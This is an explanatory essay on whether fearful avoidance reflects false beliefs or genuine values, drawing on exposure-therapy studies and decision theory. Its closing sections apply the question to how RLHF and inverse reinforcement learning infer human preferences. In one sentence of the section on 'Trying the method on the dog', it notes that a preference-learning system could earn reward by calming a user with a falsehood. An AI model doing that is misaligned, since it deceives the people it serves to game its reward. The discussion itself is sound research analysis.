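Some people say that a spider is harmless and still run from it. Elsey and Kindt's experiments show how this conflict can appear in people's answers. In one, 60 people with a fear of needles and 73 without rated the chance of various problems during an injection, such as the needle breaking off in their arm. The fearful group gave higher ratings. The researchers then told everyone that 50 phobic patients had had the injection, and offered a 25-euro prize for accurate guesses about how many had experienced each problem.

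With money at stake, the two groups made very similar guesses. Of the 60 fearful people, 32 thought they had probably lowered their estimates of physical harm, and 29 of those said they did so because they knew such events were unlikely. In four more experiments, fearful people who were told to consider whether they would bet on an event rated physical danger lower than those who weren't, though the result was less certain for snakes. The instruction had little effect on how terrible they expected to feel.

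Elsey and Kindt suggest that when people first answer, they may not be thinking in true probabilities and may give a high number to convey how much the event matters to them. If so, a rating that appears to measure how likely an event is also partly measures how bad it would be, and the same could be true of ratings in the older questionnaire studies.

One explanation for the conflict is that the person gives a realistic estimate when calm, but a hidden, higher estimate takes over near the spider. If so, danger ratings should rise as the spider gets closer. Hengen and Alpers cite a study in which people with a spider phobia gave higher ratings than others for both the chance of a bite and the resulting injuries, even when away from the feared situation. So fear in the moment can't be the only source of the high ratings. To find out how much being near the spider adds, researchers would need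 to question the same people at several distances, ideally with a bet at each one.

The person may instead jump back without any belief about danger, before weighing anything. Similarly, some patients in the button-pressing task held back even when pressing would have prevented a loss. Someone reacting this way might jump back even if that meant stepping off a curb.

The person may also be right about the spider and leave because being near it feels awful. Elsey and Kindt cite a study of people with animal phobias in which 25 percent reported concerns about harm or catastrophe, while 50 percent focused on an emotion, particularly disgust. If a drug removed the fear without changing beliefs, people who leave because of the feeling could stay, but someone convinced the spider would bite should still want to leave. The drug might also suppress an automatic reaction, though, so it wouldn't separate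 all three explanations.

The explanations can also reinforce each other. Some people conclude that they are in danger because they feel anxious, so an unpleasant feeling supports a false belief. And fear can create real danger, as when someone trembles on a ladder.

### A model with two kinds of spider belief

Smith, Moutoussis and Bilek (2021) modeled the hidden-belief explanation in *Simulating the computational mechanisms of cognitive and behavioral psychotherapeutic interventions*. Their model uses active inference, in which a simulated person infers what is going on and chooses actions they expect to lead to outcomes they prefer. The person has an explicit belief about whether the spider is dangerous, which they could report. They have also learned implicit beliefs about what will happen if they approach or avoid it, but can't report these.

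Another parameter sets how much the explicit belief controls those expectations. At 0.9, a person who is sure the spider is safe expects contact with it to go well. At 0.1, the same person still implicitly expects serious harm with 90 percent probability, so they run away even though they sincerely say the spider is safe.

The researchers then simulated exposure therapy by preventing escape for up to 200 time steps, during which nothing bad happened. The table shows what the simulated person had learned by the time they reliably approached the spider.

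| Explicit belief at the start | Its control over expectations | Contact needed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent sure of danger | Strong | About 100 steps | They now believe the spider is safe |
| 90 percent sure of danger | Weak | About 100 steps | They still call it dangerous but no longer expect harm from approaching |
| Undecided | Weak | Under 50 steps | They remain undecided but no longer expect harm from approaching |
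| 90 percent sure of safety | Strong | None | Nothing, because they approached from the start |
| 90 percent sure of safety | Weak | A short period | They stop expecting harm, but only while they think the spider is safe |

A therapist would see the same recovery in the first two rows. But the person in the first row still has the old expectations about dangerous spiders, so they may start running again if they meet a spider that seems dangerous. The person in the second row is better protected because they can approach a spider without having to think it is safe. Smith, Moutoussis and Bilek therefore predict that the effects of exposure will last longer if therapists first make patients unsure about the danger and help them act less on their thoughts, instead of trying to convince them that they are safe. This prediction comes from simulations and still needs testing with patients.

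The model can't show that a hidden belief is the right explanation, because it assumes that people act almost optimally on their beliefs, so any harmful avoidance has to come from an inaccurate belief. We could also relabel "serious harm" as "unbearable fear" without changing any numbers. The 90 percent expectation might then be correct, and the person would be avoiding something that does happen to them.

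### Why don't harmless encounters correct the belief?

Moutoussis and colleagues argue that avoidance alone shouldn't preserve a false belief forever, because occasional harmless encounters should wear it down (*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*). They describe rodents that learned to jump a barrier to escape a shock. After the researchers switched off the shock, the animals kept jumping for many trials, but they sometimes jumped late and no shock came. After 270 trials, they were staying past the time when the shock used to come.

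The same argument follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a walker thinks there is a 5 percent chance that local dogs never bite and a 95 percent chance that they bite half the time. After one harmless encounter, the chance that the dogs are safe becomes

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.095

or about 10 percent. It passes 50 percent after five harmless encounters and reaches 98 percent after ten. A less extreme belief takes longer to correct. If the walker's alternative is that dogs bite one time in ten, it takes 28 harmless encounters to pass 50 percent.

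But Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that anxious people may stop considering the harmless explanation when they are afraid, which in effect sets its probability to zero. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so they learn nothing about safety from the encounter.

They also suggest that people may treat harmless encounters as near misses. A gambler who needs a six and rolls a five may feel that a six is due, although the five doesn't affect the next roll. Similarly, a frightened person may decide that something terrible almost happened and become more convinced of the danger. This would explain how a fear can grow without any harm occurring, but it was a hypothesis when they published it, and they proposed testing it with a gambling game in which people narrowly escape large losses.

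Avoidance can also persist without any failure of learning. If a walker avoids dogs because passing one always brings a minute of dread, harmless encounters confirm what the walker expected. Moutoussis and colleagues count finding a situation highly unpleasant as a "belief", so the persistence they set out to explain needn't involve a false belief about danger.

### Exposure therapy as an experiment

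In exposure therapy, people repeatedly face what they fear in safe conditions so they can test their predictions. For example, a patient who expects to have a heart attack if they panic on a bus can ride the bus and find out. According to an influential theory by Michelle Craske and colleagues, patients learn from the gap between what they predicted and what happened, called expectancy violation, and they learn more when the gap is larger.

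Winkler, Koval and colleagues explain in *Does prediction error during exposure relate to clinical outcomes* (2022) that, on this theory, the patient forms a new memory of safety, which competes with the old memory of danger instead of erasing it. The new memory is tied to the place where it formed, so the fear may return elsewhere. Therapists who follow the theory ask patients for a prediction before each exposure, discourage subtle precautions that could explain a good result, and vary the setting.

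Few studies have tested whether larger violations of patients' expectations lead to better outcomes, and their results are mixed. Winkler and colleagues argue that part of the problem is how researchers calculate the violation. They usually subtract what happened from what the patient expected, so a patient who expected a 9 and experienced a 6 gets the same score as one who expected a 4 and experienced a 1, even if the first is far more ill. A link between this score and recovery could also come entirely from one of the two numbers rather than the difference between them.

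In *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, Hilleke, Lang and colleagues (2025) instead studied how afraid patients expected to be. They analyzed 3,376 exposure exercises by 268 people who had panic disorder with agoraphobia, a fear of places where escape would be difficult. Patients took buses, visited supermarkets and went into a forest, then faced two situations chosen for them individually. Before each exercise, they predicted their maximum fear on a scale from 0 to 10, and afterwards they recorded the actual maximum.

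For their first bus trip, the 241 patients with usable records expected an average fear of 7.7 and experienced 5.8. About 53 percent overestimated their fear by more than a point, 40 percent were within a point and 7 percent underestimated it by more than a point.

As patients repeated the exercises, their expected fear fell by 1.38 points and their experienced fear by 1.26. They kept overestimating their fear by about 1.5 points, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Patients whose expected fear fell more also recovered more on two of five symptom measures right after treatment and on all five at follow-up. Changes in the gap between expected and experienced fear didn't predict recovery on any measure.

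Patients may have been learning even though the gap stayed stable. Suppose a patient's fear drops by half a point on each trip, and each trip moves their expectation a third of the way toward the fear they just felt. The expectation will settle about 1.5 points above the actual fear and stay there, because the fear keeps falling. If the fear stopped falling, the gap would close.

The link between expected fear and recovery is also less informative than it looks. Two of the questionnaires measure how frightening people find bodily sensations and how anxious they feel in advance, which is nearly the same as measuring expected fear again. For one measure at follow-up, the statistical model accounted for 99 percent of the differences in improvement. That is hard to believe for a questionnaire whose scores correlate at only 0.78 when people take it twice, so the estimated strength of the link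 deserves little trust.

The study also didn't measure whether patients still expected a heart attack. Hilleke and colleagues cite work by Pittig and colleagues on beliefs about such catastrophes in people with various anxiety disorders. In that work, the size of the difference between what patients expected and what happened didn't by itself predict whether treatment succeeded. But a larger difference seemed to help patients change their beliefs, and patients whose beliefs changed more did better.

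The overestimates do show that people can be mistaken even when they avoid fear for its own sake. C takes a detour to avoid an expected 2 units of fear from passing a dog, but this estimate may be too high. If C overestimates fear as much as the average patient did on the first bus trip, the real figure is about three-quarters of that, or 1.5 units. This conversion is crude, because a fear rating of 6 may not be exactly twice as unpleasant as a 3. Still, C would have good reason to take a detour whose inconvenience is 1 unit, while someone who expected 1.2 units of fear but would feel only 0.9 would do better to walk past the dog.

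### Why recovery doesn't identify the cause

Suppose A, B and C all complete exposure therapy and start walking past the dog. A may have learned that the chance of a bite is 0.001, not 0.1, which cuts the expected disutility of walking past from 2 units to 0.02. B may have come to mind a bite less, so it counts as 500 units instead of 2,000 and the expected disutility falls to 0.5. C's fear may have dropped from 2 units to 0.5, which brings the total to 0.52. All three now prefer walking past to a detour with a disutility of 1 unit, and an observer who knows only that therapy worked can't tell which of them had a false belief.

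Measuring beliefs during therapy helps, but it doesn't settle the question. If people treat anxiety as a sign of danger, anything that calms them could also lower their estimate of the danger, so their belief would change because they had recovered. Treatment can also lower people's ratings of how bad a feared event would be, as Foa and colleagues found. In Hilleke and colleagues' study, patients' actual fear fell almost as much as their expected fear.

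Failed treatment is also hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Non-Response After Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders* (Sasin, Rybczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about half of patients respond well or recover after cognitive behavioral therapy. It suggests that for some of the others, the central problem may be difficulty tolerating uncertainty rather than a distorted estimate of the odds. Someone who can't bear a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster will get little relief from learning that the chance is that small. But a patient with a false belief could also fail to improve because the exercises never tested it. Researchers have not yet checked whether the proposed categories can guide treatment.

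Stronger evidence would come from changing the belief before the person has any practice with the feared situation. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient they call Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she thought everyone there was very well dressed and would mock her looks. She stood outside one for an hour, hidden from view, and saw that most people were dressed casually. She said this gave her enough courage to start going in. Standing near the shop for an hour may also have calmed her, but she learned what the customers wore before she had practiced facing them.

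## When should avoidance count as a genuine value?

By the working definition, B's detours reflect a genuine value and A's don't, because only B would still take them if both had accurate beliefs. The definition is harder to apply when the person wants to avoid the fear itself, or when their values change during treatment.

### Caution that is nearly always unnecessary

B may be judging the danger accurately even though about 999 of every 1,000 detours B takes achieve nothing. People put up with smoke detectors that go off whenever someone burns toast because a detector that missed a fire would be far worse. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applies the same reasoning to fear in *The smoke detector principle* (2018).

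Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do as much harm as losing 10,000. If running always works, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1 percent. Now suppose the animal hears 1,000 such noises, each with a 2 percent chance of being a lion. Running every time uses 100,000 calories. Staying put every time does harm equivalent to losing about 200,000, because about 20 of the noises are lions. The animal should therefore run every time, even though there is no lion about 980 of those times.

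Nesse puts the share of false alarms at 99 percent, but that is right only for noises exactly at the threshold, where the chance of a lion is 1 percent. The threshold also rises if the defense is unreliable. *What's Your Law?* (Nesse, 2004) gives a general rule that compares the expected harm with and without the defense. If running only halved the harm from a lion, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of a lion was above 2 percent.

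This argument is about what helped animals survive, which may not be what a person cares about. Someone who has a panic attack in a supermarket may have an alarm that natural selection set sensibly. Nesse, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, calls such false alarms "normal and optimal, albeit terribly distressing", and the person may badly want to be rid of them. So although a long record of false alarms doesn't show that someone has a false belief, the person may not value the alarms, even if there is a good evolutionary reason for them.

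### Does caution need a false belief?

Supporters of error management theory argue that natural selection gave people biased beliefs because some errors did more harm than others. For example, people tend to think an approaching object will arrive sooner than it does, which gives them time to prepare. On this view, some human caution rests on false beliefs that were useful to our ancestors.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that people can be cautious without any false belief if they consider one kind of error worse than the other. In their example, George Clooney is deciding whether to approach women in a bar, and he thinks a missed opportunity is so much worse than a slap that a 1 percent chance of success justifies an approach. If he knows that exactly 2 percent of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98 percent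 of the time. This makes him look deluded even though all his beliefs are accurate.

Missing a danger doesn't have to be much worse than a false alarm for this to happen. In McKay and Efferson's model, if a miss is *z* times as bad as a false alarm, caution becomes the better choice once the chance of danger exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *z*). The threshold is 50 percent when the two errors are equally bad, 10 percent when a miss is nine times as bad, and 1 percent when it is 99 times as bad.

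McKay and Efferson accept that a biased belief could be useful if people could not form accurate ones, perhaps because the necessary brain circuitry would use too much energy. Someone who can judge exactly when an object will arrive can simply move out of the way early, but someone who judges arrival times badly does better to guess too early than too late. Johnson and colleagues (2013) are more confident that humans needed to evolve biases to behave adaptively.

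*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) tested both ideas in an experiment. Participants' choices responded to unequal error costs, but a prompt meant to trigger one proposed bias, a readiness to detect a living agent behind events, had no detectable effect. The experiment tested only one bias with one prompt, so people could still have evolved to overestimate the danger from snakes or heights.

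Caution that depends on a false belief fails the working definition, even if the belief is useful. But correcting that belief can do harm if another false belief offsets it. Suppose a pianist would lose 2,000 units from a dog bite but puts the loss at 200, having never considered what a damaged tendon would mean. The pianist also thinks the dog bites one passer-by in 100, when the true figure is one in 1,000. The two errors cancel out, so the pianist's expected loss of 2 units is correct. If a friend corrects only the odds, the pianist's estimate will fall to 0.2 and the pianist will walk past the dog. The definition therefore has to require that all the relevant beliefs are accurate.

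### Fear as part of the harm

C takes the detour because being near the dog is horrible, whether or not it bites. Ordinary expected utility theory usually counts only what eventually happens, so it leaves out this distress. In 2001, the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended the theory to include anticipatory utility, which is how good or bad people feel now about what may happen later. *Anticipatory Utility* describes related models, including one that takes people's fear of AIDS testing as given and is used to find a policy that encourages them to get tested anyway.

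*Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) uses anticipatory utility to explain why people put off seeing a doctor. In one study it cites, 40 percent of high-risk patients declined a free genetic test for susceptibility to breast and ovarian cancer. In another, women whose breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing.

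The patient in Kőszegi's model knows the correct odds and interprets news correctly. The patient's current mood depends on the health they expect later, and bad news may lower that mood more than good news raises it. If so, learning the diagnosis makes the patient feel worse on average, apart from any benefit of better treatment. The table uses invented numbers to compare two patients. Each has a 10 percent chance of bad news, and each one's mood is the square root of the health they expect.

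| | Patient with a lump | Patient with an inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Health if the news is good | 100 | 100 |
| Health if the news is bad and they get the right treatment | 20 | 92 |
| Health if the news is bad and they don't | 10 | 82 |
| Feeling without a diagnosis | 9.54 | 9.91 |
| Average feeling after a diagnosis | 9.45 | 9.96 |

Both patients would gain 10 points of health from the right treatment if the news were bad. But the patient with the lump stays away because the worst possible news is much worse, while the patient with the inflammation sees the doctor. Kőszegi proves more generally that fear almost never keeps people from a useful visit when the news can't change their expectations much. Fear also never stops them from taking precautions that bring no news, such as putting on sunscreen. These predictions could help an observer tell why someone avoids the doctor, since a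 person who wrongly thinks doctors are useless would skip the minor visits too.

Kőszegi doesn't claim that anyone has proved anxiety causes the delays, and later evidence is mixed. In a US survey, *Association of cancer worry and perceived risk with doctor avoidance* (2014), worry about cancer predicted doctor avoidance among people aged 50 and over, but their perceived risk did not. Among younger people, the pattern was reversed. But avoidance is common. Spitznagel, in *Why a Fear of Doctors Runs in My Family*, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 92 studies in which nearly one in three people avoided medical information or were likely to.

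Kőszegi's patient meets the working definition if "accurate" means having the right odds. If it meant knowing the diagnosis, nobody's wish not to know could count as genuine, because applying the definition would always involve giving them the information they wanted to avoid.

Fear that rests on a mistake is a less clear case. Suppose a walker feels 2 units of dread near every dog, but only because she wrongly believes that dogs often bite. She would dislike dread just as much if her beliefs were accurate, so that dislike is a genuine value. The amount of dread is a fact about her situation, and it would change if the belief did. A detour of 1 unit to avoid a dog is therefore sensible today, but she also has a good reason to get rid of the false belief.

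Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how many dogs the walker will meet. Suppose statistics don't help, but the dread falls by a tenth each time the walker passes a dog. It drops below 1 unit at the eighth dog, and by the 17th, the total dread is less than the total inconvenience of 17 detours. A walker who meets a dog every day would be better off in under three weeks, but one who meets a dog once a year might reasonably keep taking the detour, even if they know their fear is exaggerated.

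### Wanting to know early

Other anxious people want news as soon as possible, even when they can't do anything about it. They may dislike not knowing, or they may want time to plan. In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, 227 people imagined spending an hour locked in a room, after which they might win or lose 1,000 dollars. They said whether they would pay up to 100 dollars to learn the outcome at the start of the hour, even though knowing would not change it.

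The researchers' model explains the wish to know entirely through planning. People who know the outcome can plan for the event if it is coming and save the effort if it isn't. In the researchers' illustrative example, paying for the news beats the best alternative by 0.14 units when the event has a 70 percent chance. At 30 percent, people do better by 0.14 units if they forget about it, and at 90 percent, they do slightly better if they plan without asking.

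Participants wanted the news more when the event was more likely. This fits planning better than a simple dislike of uncertainty, which should be strongest at 50 percent. But they were also keener to hear about wins than losses, and the odds affected their interest more for wins. They may have wanted to enjoy the good news for longer, which would again be anticipatory utility.

People with more physical symptoms of anxiety valued the news more overall, but wanted it less than others did when it was free. That is odd if they have a taste for knowing, which should be easiest to satisfy when the news is free. The choices were also hypothetical. A stronger test would keep people too busy to plan during the hour. If they still paid for the news, planning couldn't be the reason. If they stopped paying, their wish to know probably depended on a belief, possibly wrong, that planning helps.

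### Wanted for its own sake, or because of a belief

Philosophers distinguish between things people want for their own sake, which have final or intrinsic value for them, and things they want because of what they lead to, which have instrumental value. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccine only because she doesn't want flu. The total value of an outcome *o* to a person is:

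V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over other outcomes *x*

Here r(*o*) is the value of the outcome for its own sake. The impact is the difference the person thinks the outcome makes to the expected value of each other outcome. For A, the detour is worth −1 for its own sake, but A thinks it removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 units to a bite, so its impact is 2 and its total value is 1. With the correct odds, the impact is 0.02 and the total is −0.98. A's final values, −1 for the detour and −20 for the bite, are the same in both calculations.

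B could also dislike bites partly because of what B believes they lead to, like the walker who thinks any bite means rabies. So an observer who has established that B strongly dislikes bites still has to ask why.

De Font-Reaulx argues that this structure lets an observer predict values a person has never shown. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because we know they want to stay healthy. But De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do when a value depends on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think smoking barely affects their health.

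People can also come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it because of a mistake. Someone might avoid dogs because of a false belief about rabies, spend 20 years walking quiet back streets instead, and come to like those streets. The working definition counts that liking as genuine, which seems right. But it might also count a learned aversion that has outlasted the belief behind it, like the one that stops a walker at the first gate in Zorowitz and colleagues' model. Both persist after the person learns the facts, so distinguishing them requires another criterion.

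### How to decide that a choice was a mistake

Because behavior alone can't show which choices are mistakes, every test needs some outside standard. In the working definition, that standard is what the person would choose if informed. Its main weakness is that people can learn some things only through experience, and the experience may change what they want. B might need weeks around dogs to learn what passing one calmly is like, and might then rate a bite at 500 units instead of 2,000. The lower rating could mean that B has learned a bite is less terrible than it seemed, or just that B now minds it less.

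If B is glad of the change afterwards, that is only weak evidence that the change was good, because a drug that made people indifferent to injury would probably leave them glad too. If B was well informed both before and after, the definition counts both the old value and the new one as genuine and gives no way to choose between them. The fairest approach is probably to explain the likely change to B beforehand and let B decide whether to go ahead.

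We could instead ask what people endorse on calm reflection. A walker may decide at breakfast to pass the dog, turn back on seeing it, and later say the breakfast decision was right. This would help with the learned aversion, which the walker may regard as a nuisance. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that a choice about which choices should count is just another choice. If the walker makes it at a safe distance from the dog, it may favor the breakfast decision, which was also made at a safe distance. Asking the walker which of these judgments to trust would require yet another choice, and so on without end. A calm person may also misjudge the fear, either by forgetting how bad it is or by expecting it to be worse than it turns out to be, as many exposure patients did.

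The economists Bernheim and Rangel propose respecting people's choices by default. They treat one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They exclude choices people made while misunderstanding their options, such as when they weren't paying attention or wrongly predicted the consequences. An excluded choice counts as a mistake if it conflicts with the person's other choices. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of a car because they looked the wrong way, which doesn't mean they wanted to be hit.

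They also discuss anxiety attacks that are both unpleasant and paralyzing. They argue that if a person can't make a sound decision during an attack, we should predict what that person would choose if they could think clearly but still felt just as bad, rather than what someone without the anxiety would choose. This seems right for C, because it corrects the faulty decision-making while still taking the fear into account.

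The method works less well if A has avoided dogs all their life, because A may never have made a well-informed choice about dogs that the detours could conflict with. An observer could try to work out what A would choose with the right odds, but that brings back the informed-choice test and its problems. Deciding which choices to exclude can also become circular. Bite statistics can show that A has the odds wrong, but not how much a bite should matter to B. An observer convinced that B's dislike is excessive could call it a failure to understand the options, exclude every choice B makes near a dog, and then find no evidence that the dislike is a genuine value.

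Seeking treatment seems a more practical test because nobody has to judge the person's values, but it can show only that they want to change, not that they have a false belief. C could know the odds perfectly and still want therapy, because life would be more pleasant without the fear. Until the therapy works, C has good reason to keep taking the detour. Other people seek treatment because their family or employer wants them to.

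Concluding that people who don't seek treatment are content with their fear is even riskier. In Kőszegi's model, the patients who stay away are those with the most to fear from the news, and exposure therapy requires people to face what they avoid. Some of the people who most want to change may therefore never make an appointment. A may not make one for a different reason, because anyone convinced that dogs are dangerous will think avoiding them is sensible and needs no treatment.

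Clinicians can also mistake an unusual value for a symptom. B's detours are almost all unnecessary, and friends may find them absurd. If their teasing makes B miserable, B might meet the requirement that a phobia cause distress. Nesse warns that blocking a natural defense is often safe but occasionally does serious harm, as when too much cough medicine after surgery leads to pneumonia. A therapist might train B to walk past every dog and report a complete recovery. But if B still minded a bite as much as before, each walk past a dog would carry an expected loss of 2 units, compared with a loss of 1 for the detour.

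## What follows for AI systems that learn from human behavior?

Developers often train AI systems on comparisons. A person looks at two short clips of a robot at work, or two replies from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which is a program that scores clips or replies so that the scores predict people's choices, and train the system to behave in ways that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

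Chance of choosing the first clip = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(score of the second − score of the first))

If the first clip scores 1 unit higher, the person picks it about 73 percent of the time.

False beliefs can affect these choices because a clip usually ends before all the consequences are known. Suppose one clip ends with a walker standing beside the small loose dog, and another shows a detour of 1 unit that ends safely at home. A, B and C all prefer the detour. A thinks the dog has a one-in-ten chance of biting, B minds a bite 100 times as much as most people, and C loses 2 units to fear near any dog. Neither clip shows a bite, so what the system learns depends on how it assumes people score clips.

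### Three ways to score a clip

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three scores. The partial return adds up only the rewards in the clip. The cumulative advantage adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. The bootstrapped return adds the person's estimate of future rewards to the partial return. The table shows what a system using each score would infer from A's choice.

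| Score | Formula | What the system would conclude about A |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of *r*(*s*, *a*) | Standing beside the dog is itself a loss of 2 units |
| Cumulative advantage | Sum of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*) | A bite is a loss of 2,000 units |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of *r*(*s*, *a*), plus *V*(last state) | A dislikes being near the dog or expects a loss later, and further comparisons can show which |

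A system that uses the partial return mistakes A for C. The clip contains no bite, so the system attributes the whole loss to standing beside the dog. Christiano and colleagues made the partial return popular, and Marklund and Van Roy point to experiments by that group in which the learned rewards included rewards that people were only anticipating.

A system that uses the cumulative advantage mistakes A for B, like any observer who assumes that A knows the true odds.

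Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the three scores with a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where each step carries a small penalty. One clip shows one step to the left, and the other shows two steps. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so by that score everyone should prefer the shorter clip. But someone who thinks the left side is a dead end will sensibly prefer the longer one. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the shorter one because it seems to lead almost straight to the treasure.

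A system that correctly models the grid as not wrapping around, and uses the cumulative advantage, will infer that the second person likes the left edge for its own sake. With the bootstrapped return, the system can instead infer that the person wants only the treasure and expects good things to follow from the left edge.

### How the method separates goals from beliefs

The bootstrapped return counts rewards at every step but adds the person's expectations only once, at the end. If two clips end in the same state, the expectations cancel out, so the person's choice between them depends only on the rewards. Clips with different endings then reveal the expectations. The system can keep the rewards, discard the expectations and make its own predictions.

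Marklund and Van Roy prove that a person's preferences among complete futures can be inferred from their comparisons of clips if two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function represents those preferences, including preferences among gambles between futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, even if that imagined future is completely wrong. Given both axioms, at least one combination of rewards and expectations fits all the person's comparisons, and the rewards in any such combination rank complete futures as the person does.

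The second axiom includes the condition that the person imagines a clip affecting the future only temporarily, so that things turn out much the same in the long run wherever the clip ends. Some anxious people may not meet this condition, such as someone who believes that one bite would ruin the rest of their life and that avoiding it would keep them safe for good.

The theorem is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behavior alone fits any reward function, because its axioms add assumptions about how people choose and the clips show outcomes as well as actions. A person watching a clip can see whether the robot reached the treasure, so their choice gives the system some evidence of how much that matters.

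Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 25-square grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer wall and come out on the other side. The system recovered the same goal from both. However, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more questions than any anxious person would answer about dogs.

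Learning was also slower when the simulated person's expectations about the future were large compared with the rewards in the clips. This could be a particular problem with anxious people, who may expect a disaster just after the clip ends. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place.

### Trying the method on the dog

The next table shows what A, B and C would choose in three comparisons if they score clips by the bootstrapped return.

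| Comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walk that ends beside the dog, or a detour that ends at home | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| A walk past the dog that ends at home without a bite, or a detour that ends at home | Walk | Walk | Detour |
| One walk with a bite, or 100 walks with a detour | Bite | Detours | Bite |

The second comparison identifies C, because the clip shows that the dog did not bite and only C still minds having been near it. The third identifies B, for whom a bite is worse than 100 detours. That leaves A, whose detours come from a false belief about what happens next, and the system can determine this without asking A for a probability.

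The method would fail if A judged the decision in the clip rather than its outcome. A might watch the walker get home safely and still prefer the detour, because A thinks walking past the dog was reckless and the walker was lucky. This amounts to choosing by cumulative advantage with false beliefs, and Marklund and Van Roy show that none of the three scores then recovers what the person wants. Their tests used simulated people, so the results don't show how often real people choose this way.

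C's case has to be handled separately because the bootstrapped return corrects only for mistakes about what happens after the clip. A clip can show C beside a dog, but C has to imagine the fear. Many patients in exposure therapy expected more fear than they felt, and C may also overestimate the fear when comparing clips. The system would then learn that being near a dog is worse for C than it is.

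The fear may also depend on a false belief about bites, in which case it could disappear once C learned the facts. A system that had recorded "near a dog" as a loss of 2 units would keep planning detours that C no longer needed. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that defining rewards by what the system can observe is a strong assumption, though they expect researchers can relax it.

One solution would be to treat "near a dog and afraid" and "near a dog and calm" as different states. The system could then learn that C minds only the first, and could help C either avoid the dog or feel less afraid. But it would have to work out how C feels, and it could earn reward by calming C with a falsehood.

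### When the system is wrong about the person

Estimating what people feel or believe introduces its own errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyzes systems that see only outward signs, such as text and clicks, and must infer hidden facts, which can include a user's beliefs and mood. The paper uses "belief" to mean the probabilities the system assigns to these hidden facts, so the error it studies is the system's, not the user's.

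They derive an upper limit on the error in the learned reward. One part of the limit comes from having too few comparisons, and collecting four times as many cuts it in half. The rest comes mainly from the system's mistakes about the hidden facts, and more comparisons don't directly reduce it. For example, a system that mistakes C's calm for fear won't correct that mistake just by asking C to compare more clips. With the settings they use, this second part is roughly proportional to the square root of the system's belief error when that error is small, so halving it requires cutting the belief error to a quarter.

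Systems that learn from actions face a similar problem. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one. The distance is 0 if the two rank every possible plan in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the system assumes transition probabilities or a discount factor that differs at all from what the person acts on, the usual methods can't guarantee an error below 0.5. Being wrong about how randomly the person chooses doesn't cause this problem.

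Suppose a calibrated walker believes that the dog bites one passer-by in 1,000 and would lose 20 units from a bite. Walking past has an expected loss of 0.02 units. An observer who thinks the walker believes the odds are one in 500 could explain this loss in two ways:

| Explanation | Reward for a bite | Reward for passing without a bite | Expected reward at 1 in 500 | Expected reward at 1 in 1,000 |
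|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walker mildly dislikes bites | −10 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| The walker loves bites and hates uneventful walks | 4,980 | −10 | −0.02 | −5.01 |

Both explanations fit the walker's behavior, but an observer that accepts the second and later learns the true odds will plan detours to save the walker from an imaginary loss of 5.01 units. An observer with a smaller error about the odds could make the same mistake, although the invented rewards would have to be larger.

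This is a worst case, and common sense removes most of the danger here. If the observer assumes that nobody enjoys bites and that an uneventful walk is neutral, only the first explanation remains, and it is wrong by a factor of two. Skalse and Abate suggest ruling out some reward functions in this way, but warn against ruling out the true one. With A, the observer could be wrong about the odds by a factor of 100, so the inferred penalty for a bite would still be badly wrong.

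Better models of behavior should help, as they did in Chan and colleagues' simulations. But in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to remove every error from these models, because that would require a complete account of how preferences produce behavior, which would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.

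### Doubting what the AI system can do

People who compare clips may also misjudge the AI system's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use the example of a self-driving car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but an imperfect car could go over the edge. Someone who overestimates the car's ability might prefer the clip of the cliff road and so train the car to take a road it can't handle. A nervous passenger might underestimate a capable car and train it to take needless detours.

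Dandekar and colleagues model this by changing the cumulative advantage so that people compare each action with how they think the system will behave after training, rather than with the best possible behavior. The researchers argue that people should ideally judge clips by what the trained system will actually be able to do.

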